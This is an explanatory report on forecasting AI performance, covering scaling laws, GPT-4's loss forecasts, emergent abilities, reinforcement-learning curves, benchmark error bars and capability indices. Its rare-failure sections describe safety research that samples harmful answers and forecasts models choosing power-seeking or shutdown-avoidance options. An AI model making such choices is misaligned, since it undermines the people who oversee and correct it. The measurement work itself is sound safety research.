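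Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for formulas that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the one the standard method returns. They then extended the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these formulas to 300 times the largest run. The two formulas' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

At Chinchilla's scale, fourteen times more computing power would lower the loss by only about 0.06, or 3%. Because the curve is so flat, a small error in loss corresponds to a huge error in computing power. It is therefore much easier to forecast the loss for a given budget than the budget needed for a given loss, so the error is less of a problem for a developer who has already fixed the budget.

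The easier kind of forecast did well in a public test. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one model in an open suite called Delphi, reports that the team registered a forecast of the loss for its largest run before the result was known. The run produced a 25-billion-parameter model and used about 300 times as much computing power as the forecast had relied on. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

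Forecast accuracy depends heavily on the method, though. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The Delphi team's own forecasts had an average error of 0.018, while a plain fit of the Hoffmann formula to the smaller runs was off by 0.149, almost six times the forecast gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Forecasts from very small pilots can be similarly imprecise. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, and its forecasts for models up to 20 times larger had a typical error of about 8%. The researchers say the law "transfers cleanly", and the general trend does, but an 8% error is too large for choosing between two good designs.

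### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI could not feasibly tune a run of that size by trial and error, so it built its training software to behave predictably across scales. Shortly after the run started, it forecast the final loss with the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is computing power, b is negative and c corresponds to E. It fitted the formula using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data, and the result was very close to the forecast.

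OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Its formula was

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Suppose a small model's typical pass rate is 10%, so the left-hand side is 2.30, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves that 2.30. Three such increases raise the typical pass rate from 10% to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. The logarithm follows a smooth curve, but the pass rate rises in uneven steps.

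The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI charts the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reports that the forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The method works only if every pilot model solves each problem at least once in many attempts, because it uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero. It therefore could not be used for problems that small models never solve, which are the ones where a new ability would show.

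OpenAI gives one example of a task it found hard to forecast, called Hindsight Neglect. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds, when luck made it turn out the other way. Larger models had been getting worse at this, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but its accuracy was close to 100%.

### From a probability to a right answer

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why scores on multiple-choice tests can be erratic even when the loss is smooth. It traces how each question is scored. The model first assigns a log-probability to the right answer, as one possible continuation among everything it could write. Taking the exponential gives a probability, and dividing this by the total probability of the listed options gives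 the right answer's share among them. The test marks the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share.

The table follows one invented question with four options through these steps, for three models of increasing size.

| Model | Log-probability of right answer | Probability of right answer | Probabilities of wrong answers | Share among the options | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
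| Small | −3.91 | 2% | 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 50% | Right |
| Medium | −3.22 | 4% | 6%, 1%, 1% | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | −2.12 | 12% | 8%, 2%, 2% | 50% | Right |

The log-probability of the right answer rises steadily, but the medium model gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer has risen even faster. This can happen if a model learns that the answer should be the name of a French city before it learns which city. A forecaster who knew exactly how the right answer's probability would grow would still not know whether the model would get the question right.

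Schaeffer and colleagues checked how common this is in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between computing power and the score at each step. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. That fell to about 40% once the calculation included the wrong options, and fell further when the shares were converted to right or wrong. The other benchmarks were similar. Using a Brier score instead of right or wrong did not help much, because the wrong options affect it too.

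Predicting the mark would therefore require a separate forecast for each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, which suggests that such forecasts might be possible. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not necessarily cancel the errors in these forecasts, because a shift in probability between two wrong options affects the mark only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one.

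### Emergent abilities

Questions without listed options have a different problem. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models score near zero, or no better than chance, and larger ones suddenly do well. They called these abilities *emergent*. If the jump is real, results from small models give no warning of it, which would make dangerous abilities much harder to forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. Suppose every token in a 50-token answer has to be right. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will get the whole answer right 0.5% of the time. At 95% per token, this rises to 8%, and at 99%, to 61%. The model improves gradually, but its all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then jumps. Small tests can make the jump look sharper, because a model with a true success rate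 of 0.5% has a 37% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 questions.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) turns this argument into a forecasting method. If the loss on each token of the answer falls towards zero as a power of model size N, the chance of a fully correct answer is approximately exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are constants. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 has the same form. To apply the method, the researchers measure very low success rates precisely, which takes far more attempts per question than an ordinary test.

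The reply explains many jumps, but somebody who runs a program needs all of it to work, so the leap from 8% to 61% matters even if the underlying improvement was smooth. The practical disagreement is about whether a forecaster can find the right smooth measure in advance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites research in which some jumps remained "stubbornly emergent" after a change of measure. A smoother score might not have helped with Hindsight Neglect either, because the trend there pointed in the wrong direction.

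The Delphi team handles the problem by first forecasting a smooth measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer, from computing power. It then converts this forecast to a test score with an S-shaped curve fitted to other, existing models. Below about 10²¹ operations, the suite's test scores stay near chance while the probabilities improve steadily.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead. They give each model part of a worked solution, for example the first 30% of it or a copy with some of the words hidden, and vary how much it gets to see. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Delphi models trained with less than 10²² operations score close to zero without help. When half of the words in the solution are visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scores above 7%. The researchers fit one S-shaped formula to computing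 power and hint level together, then use it to forecast the score of a larger model with no hint.

Using models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, this method predicted the score of the 10²³-operation model, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. A standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three sets of problems, the median error was 4.3 points with hinting and 21 with a standard fit. This comparison favours hinting, because the researchers chose cases in which at least one model scored zero and at least one did not, where a standard fit has the least information to use. The most accurate version also needs a stronger model as a teacher, which a frontier developer may not have. Still, the results are good evidence that a forecast is sometimes possible even when small models score zero.

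### How often a simple law holds

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how common predictable tasks are. Scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear line, or had no trend.

Some of the other 61% are predictable. An S-shaped jump fails the test for a straight line, but a forecaster might be able to fit it with another formula. The models in the earlier study were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and many probably scored near chance on the harder tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks across two studies and found that some of the patterns differed. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in the other, which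 used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models were too similar in loss.

The 39% figure therefore depends on those models and tests, and isn't the probability that a forecast will succeed. But it shows that developers can't assume a law holds for a new task just because it held for another. They also need to check the law again when the test format changes, even if the task is the same.

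### What small experiments can reveal

One explanation for irregular results is that researchers train small models badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor. At each size, they tried many random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They then fit a scaling law to the best results.

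With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 16, the law was too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it was clear but gave poor forecasts. It became accurate only with 256. Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million.

Trying 256 combinations at each of the four sizes used for fitting, from 4 to 34 million parameters, would take about a third of the compute of one run with a billion parameters. When the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so one billion-parameter run takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters.

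Long extrapolations are risky even with careful tuning. The researchers repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of E differed. The ranking of two designs far beyond the scale of the pilots therefore depends mostly on E, which the pilots can barely measure.

Their main example shows how to deal with this. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, include layers that keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range, and researchers disagreed for several years about whether to put these layers before or after other operations. In the small experiments, "before" was easier to tune and improved faster over the sizes tested. The curves implied that "after" would do better at some untested size if each design had its own E, but that "before" would stay ahead if the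 designs shared one. The researchers chose "before", as the field already had, because the curves were more reliable near the tested sizes than at the distant crossing point.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the ability of recent models comes from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from a score for each attempt. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, forecast its gains with an S-shaped curve:

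R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose two methods both start at 30% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point after 2,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU-hours). The second has a ceiling of 65% and reaches its halfway point after 8,000. The first method leads by 40% to 37% after 2,000 GPU-hours but trails by 49% to 60% after 50,000, so a developer who chose the winner of a 2,000-hour trial would pick the wrong method for the longer run.

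Khatri and colleagues found cases of this, and also found changes that raise the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, using the best choices together. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run. The curve forecast performance on held-out mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is a weaker test than forecasting performance on a new kind of task.

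The forecast also reached only twice as far as the data, whereas forecasts in pretraining have reached 300 times as far or more. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar limit. The S-shaped curve and a simpler straight line in the logarithm of computing power both fitted past results almost perfectly, but in mathematics their forecasts were reliable only up to about twice the computing power. Forecasts over the same range were noisier in coding and planning.

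Forecasting further ahead is hard, probably because a high ceiling with a late halfway point gives the same curve early in a run as a lower ceiling with an earlier one. At that stage, C is much smaller than C_mid, and the gain is approximately (A − R₀)(C / C_mid)^B. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that the ceiling cannot be estimated reliably until the run starts levelling off. It also found that pretraining loss strongly predicts the success rate after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore forecast the loss first and then use it to forecast the success rate, although the errors of the two forecasts would add up.

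Longer reasoning makes the forecast harder to state, because the same model can score differently depending on how many tokens it may use. Most of the experiments by Khatri and colleagues allowed about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and their curves still worked when they trained with outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. This shows that the method can work with longer reasoning, but it doesn't let a developer predict how much the extra tokens will help.

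Repeated attempts are another way to spend more computing power on a question, and their effect is easier to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But the forecaster needs p for each kind of problem. If half the problems have a 50% chance per attempt and the other half 1%, ten attempts will solve about 55% of them, whereas using the average chance of 25.5% would give a forecast of 95%. Even reaching 55% in practice requires some way to recognise the correct attempt.

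### Choosing the design, the data and the size of the run

These forecasts are useful before the main run starts, when a developer can still change its plans. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* describes scaling laws as essential AI infrastructure, though fitting them takes expensive computing. Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that experiments now cost developers more than the final training runs. But even a large set of pilot runs can use much less computation than one big run. Delphi's 81 smaller runs each used at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so together they used less than a quarter of the computation of Delphi's largest run.

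Choosing between designs is the easiest use, because the developer needs only the difference between two forecasts, and an error in E that affects both equally cancels out. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives an example outside language models. The researchers used laws fitted to smaller runs to plan a larger run for an agent that plays Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. The agent set a record of 54.0%.

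The loss formula can also help developers choose a model's size. With Chinchilla's training budget, a developer could train a model with 35 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens. Its forecast loss is 1.979, only 0.005 higher than Chinchilla's, and it would take about half as much computing power to run. The smaller model is probably the better choice if it will answer millions of requests and there is enough good text to train it on.

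Once a run is under way, a forecast can help researchers decide whether to stop it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well language models make such forecasts. In one example, Claude Opus 5 saw the early loss curve, settings and code of a very small model. Its forecasts of the later loss were off by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.58 when it saw only the curve. This is only one example, but it suggests that a forecaster can learn a lot from the set-up that the curve does not show.

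Choosing the training data is harder. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss for new mixtures of text and for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. But a lower loss reliably indicates a more capable model only when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama seemed the better choice when they measured loss on C4's text, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

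Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *Capability Salience Vector*. They trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions, and the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning even with equal computing power. To correct for this, they give more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability, such as the steps of a calculation, when they average the loss. The weighted loss predicted test scores much better than the ordinary one, with a typical error of a few percentage points. However, they needed the scores of more than 50 existing models on the same tests to learn the weights, so a developer can't use the method for an ability that nobody has yet tested.

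## Why averages are easier to forecast than cases, and what they hide

On new benchmarks, ADeLe could forecast o1's overall score fairly well, even though it had become much worse at identifying which questions o1 would miss. Averages are easier to forecast because good and bad luck on separate requests partly cancel out. They cancel less when the outcomes have more in common.

### The variance of an average

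Take a system that handles n requests, each with a chance p of success, and let r be the correlation between the outcomes of any two requests. The variance of the number of successes is np(1 − p) from the single requests plus n(n − 1)rp(1 − p) from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the success rate:

Variance = p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/n]

Its square root is the typical distance between the actual success rate and a forecast of p. The table gives this distance in percentage points for p = 0.9.

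| Requests | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 3.0 |

If the correlation between requests is r = 0.01, the average of 10,000 requests is only as predictable as the average of 99 independent ones, and adding more requests never brings the error below 3 points.

Ordinary uncertainty about a system is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. After a provider updates a model, for example, a forecaster might think its success rate is equally likely to be 93% or 87%. Each success then makes the higher rate, and therefore further successes, slightly more likely, which produces that correlation. A forecast of 90% will be about 3 points off however large the batch is. A change in what users ask has the same effect, and so does a grader who misjudges one kind of answer. Averaging removes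 the luck of each request but leaves any error that all the requests share. To reduce that error, the forecaster needs new information, such as 300 graded answers, which would usually show which of the two rates applies.

Benchmark scores have a milder version of this problem because the questions often come in groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The usual formula, which treats the questions as independent, gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the groups raised it to 1.34. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. In MGSM, which translates 250 school mathematics problems into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Adding passages or problems would still reduce these errors, since chance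 variation in one group is independent of that in the others.

Shared error matters less when comparing two systems. If both answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. By Miller's formula, if the two systems' scores vary equally from question to question, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference compared with no correlation. But researchers still mostly publish scores without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), even though one model's scores on two tests can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

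### Adding up and breaking down

Calibrated forecasts for single requests add up to a forecast for the batch. If an assessor gives 600 requests a 95% chance of success and 400 a 70% chance, the expected number of successes is 570 + 280 = 850. Correlation between the outcomes doesn't change this number, but it widens the range of likely totals.

The forecasts have to be calibrated for the batch in question, though. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of short requests and 65% of long ones, and an assessor gives every request an 80% chance of success. If the two kinds are equally common, the assessor is perfectly calibrated and its forecast of the overall success rate is right. For a customer who sends only long requests, the forecast would be 15 percentage points too high.

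Predicting the result of a single request takes information that the batch average doesn't contain. Two systems might each process 1,000 insurance claims, 100 of them handwritten, and get 900 right. System A has a 10% chance of error on every claim, while System B gets every typed claim right and every handwritten one wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with 10% handwritten claims | 90% | 90% |
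| Best forecast for a typed claim | 90% | 100% |
| Best forecast for a handwritten claim | 90% | 0% |
| Brier score of these forecasts | 0.09 | 0 |
| Success rate with 30% handwritten claims | 90% | 70% |

The insurer can use B safely by giving handwritten claims to its staff. Similarly, an operator could choose suitable roads for the more predictable of Zhou and colleagues' six cars. If the insurer used A, its staff would have to check every claim. But if A's errors vary randomly from run to run, running it twice and comparing the answers would reveal most of them, whereas B would repeat its mistakes.

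The last row also matters to someone who cares only about the average. Predicting 90% again for next month works for A, but for B it could be 20 points too high if more people send handwritten claims. Knowing which cases fail therefore improves forecasts of the average when the mix of requests may change.

An average success rate limits how many requests can be likely to fail, but it doesn't identify them. If a system succeeds on 90% of requests, at most a fifth of the requests can have a failure chance of 50% or more, because a fifth failing half the time would already account for the entire 10% failure rate.

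### The dispute over progress on single tasks

In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, Alyssa Vance tested whether the tasks that improve fastest from one model to the next also improve fastest at the following step. She collected published scores on individual tasks and compared each task's gains across the two steps.

In DeepMind's Gopher family of language models, a task's gain in score from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters did not predict its gain from there to Gopher itself, which has 280 billion. This was true both for the tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection, and for the subjects in MMLU. Gains up to Gopher did not predict gains from Gopher to Chinchilla either. In Google's PaLM family, a BIG-bench task's gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation in its gain from 62 to 540 billion.

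Readers raised several objections in the comments. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% is typically off by 5 points by chance. Small models guess on four-option questions and score about 25% whatever the subject, while a model near 100% has little room to improve. One commenter argued that about 60 tasks were not 60 independent observations, since all the scores came from the same few models. Others pointed out that scores often follow an S-shaped curve. If a task's score jumps somewhere between 7 and 280 billion parameters, a comparison of models that far apart in size can miss the whole rise, and the earlier gain doesn't predict it.

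Vance replied that few scores were above 90%, and that the correlation stayed at zero when she stretched the scale near 0 and 100, as BenchPress does. She also said that if the scores were pure noise, the correlation should be negative, because a middle model that scores too high on a task by chance makes the first gain look too big and the second too small.

A simple model makes this exact. Let σ² be the variance of the luck in each score, and let τ² be the variance of the real differences in how fast tasks improve, with each task improving equally at both steps. Then

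Correlation = (τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

Pure noise gives −0.5, and no noise gives 1. Vance considered whether the two effects might cancel out, but thought it unlikely that they would every time.

One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from her argument. If noise pushes the correlation below zero, a correlation of zero means there is enough real signal to offset the noise. The formula supports this, since τ² equals σ² when the correlation is zero, so tasks really do differ in how fast they improve. If most of the noise comes from the small number of questions, tests four times as long would cut σ² to about a quarter and raise the correlation to 0.5.

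The cancellation doesn't have to be exact, either. With 60 tasks, chance can easily move a measured correlation by 0.25 in either direction, so a result near zero is compatible with any τ² between 0.4σ² and 2σ². Several near-zero results in a row are therefore less surprising than Vance thought.

This interpretation assumes that performance on each task improves steadily, and the S-curve objection is that it doesn't. Both explanations are probably partly right. When a reader compared only the smaller Gopher models, which were mostly guessing, the correlation was negative, as we would expect from noise.

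Vance's analysis is good evidence against forecasting a task from its last gain alone, but a forecaster can use much more information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's task scores from its loss on individual tokens. The usual method uses only the average loss. The network's mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than the standard S-shaped formula's.

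### Averaging over many tasks

Forecasts became much more accurate when Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, averaged over tasks. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. To forecast a larger model's results, they first used a scaling law to predict its loss L, then converted the loss to an average share of wrong answers:

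Average error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ came from six smaller models, which together took about a twentieth of the computing power used for the largest. The table shows how far the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter model were from its actual error rate, as a percentage of that rate. For example, if the forecast was 44% wrong answers and the model got 40% wrong, the table would show 10%.

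| Training text | ARC-Easy (science) | LAMBADA (missing words) | OpenBookQA (science) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

The median of the single-task errors is about 17%. If 17 tasks each had an independent error of that size, their average would be off by about 4%, so cancellation could explain most of the improvement. The smallest errors are probably also partly due to luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They also kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one small model scored 10 points above chance, which removed tasks on which the small models gave little information.

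These results don't contradict Vance's. Gadre and colleagues forecast scores rather than gains, and they trained their own models at many sizes with similar methods, while Vance had to use what companies had published. Either difference would make forecasting easier even without averaging. The comparison within the table is better evidence that averaging helps, because it uses the same models for both kinds of forecast.

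Averages are not always easier to forecast than single tasks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports forecasts for OLMo 2 13B, an open model, in which some single tasks had smaller errors than averages over many tasks. These included TriviaQA and Jeopardy, which ask for short factual answers. Tasks with noisier scores generally had larger forecast errors (the correlation was 0.65), and an average that includes several such tasks can be harder to forecast than one task with less noisy scores. A developer who mainly cares about factual recall may be better off forecasting TriviaQA directly.

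A smooth average can also hide tasks that get worse. If 16 tasks improve by 5 points and one falls by 20, the average still rises by about 3.5 points. Even a perfect forecast of the average would not warn the developer about the task that got worse, and a customer may need that task.

### Rare failures

Averages mislead most when failures are rare and serious. If a system passes all 1,000 safety tests it is given, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. Even a failure rate of one in a million would produce an average of one harmful answer a day in a service that handles a million requests daily.

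Safety tests often collect only one answer to each request, so they can miss rare harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

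Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They start with the *elicitation probability* of each request, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. To do this, they convert each probability p to a score

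ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment of n requests, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives a probability threshold that about one request in n should exceed.

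In an invented example, the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, the probability has gone from an exponent of −8 to −4. If this pattern continues, the exponent halves again each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Requests | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
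|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests would almost certainly have shown no failures. Multiplying the average probability in the test by a million gives a forecast of about 0.1 failures, while adding up the probabilities along the line gives between five and six. The test average doesn't include nearly all of the risk, which comes from requests more dangerous than any in the test.

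Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment, the share of requests whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every request once. This last chance can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. With 100,000 requests that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%.

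### How well the rare-failure forecasts work

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

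In most of these tests, the behaviour was writing one specific harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model gives that sentence's probability. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In three of four cases, the method correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

They also forecast misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown, under many system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. A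 developer can use forecasts this rough to identify failures that are likely enough to investigate, but not to certify that a failure rate is below one in a million.

The method depends on two assumptions, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines in detail. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the test data. The forecast will be too low if the scores grow faster than the line, and too high if they level off. The second is that the test includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. A kind that makes up one request in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000 requests, but will appear about 100 times in a million. If it is absent, the line describes only the other requests. This is the shared error from the variance formula, and fitting the line more carefully won't remove it.

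Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random noise tends to make forecasts based on the ten highest scores too high. This could explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only about a third of the time. But on real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates, which are more dangerous. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models they tested.

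Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores follow a straight line. This reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model's other behaviour. So far they have done this only with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The training also needs a large set of requests that resemble those the model will get in deployment, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of request that nobody has collected.

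Better estimates of each elicitation probability would help too. Angell and colleagues make a copy of the model less safe, sample harmful answers from it, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 answers, they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another sampling method and suggests using its estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

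Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, rewording one request raised it from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They still report accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen requests. To check these forecasts, they took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to the test set and 70% to the deployment set. Nearly every request therefore had versions in both sets, and the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set. Real users would bring requests unlike any of the 309.

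Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test, and they drew the test and deployment requests from the same source. But attackers change their requests when they learn what works, so Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment with the newest requests. Developers could then see the highest probabilities rising before a failure occurs.

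## Extrapolating trends in the capability of the whole field

A forecast for the whole field needs a measure that works for many years, and single benchmarks rarely last that long. Models score close to zero on a hard test when it is new, but within a few years the best models get nearly everything right. Researchers have two main alternatives. A *capability index* combines results from many benchmarks into one number per system, so much of the luck in each score cancels out. A *time horizon* is the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

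### One number from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built an index on the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

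Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and model A scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. By the formula, the hard benchmark is 2 units more difficult. Model B was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it 2 units below A. Model C was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above A. C is therefore 3 units above B, although they have no benchmark in common.

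Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and looked for the values that best reproduced them. Only differences matter in the formula, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. The research institute Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

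The fit does not use release dates, but the capability of the best models still rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### The forecast for 2028

Extending the line by three years gave Ho and colleagues a forecast of about 4.4 units for October 2028. To make this easier to interpret, they compared the index with published time horizons and found that

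time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The 2028 forecast is a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper's formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The 17 weeks therefore seem to be 168-hour weeks, and anyone who reads them as four months in a normal job will underestimate the forecast.

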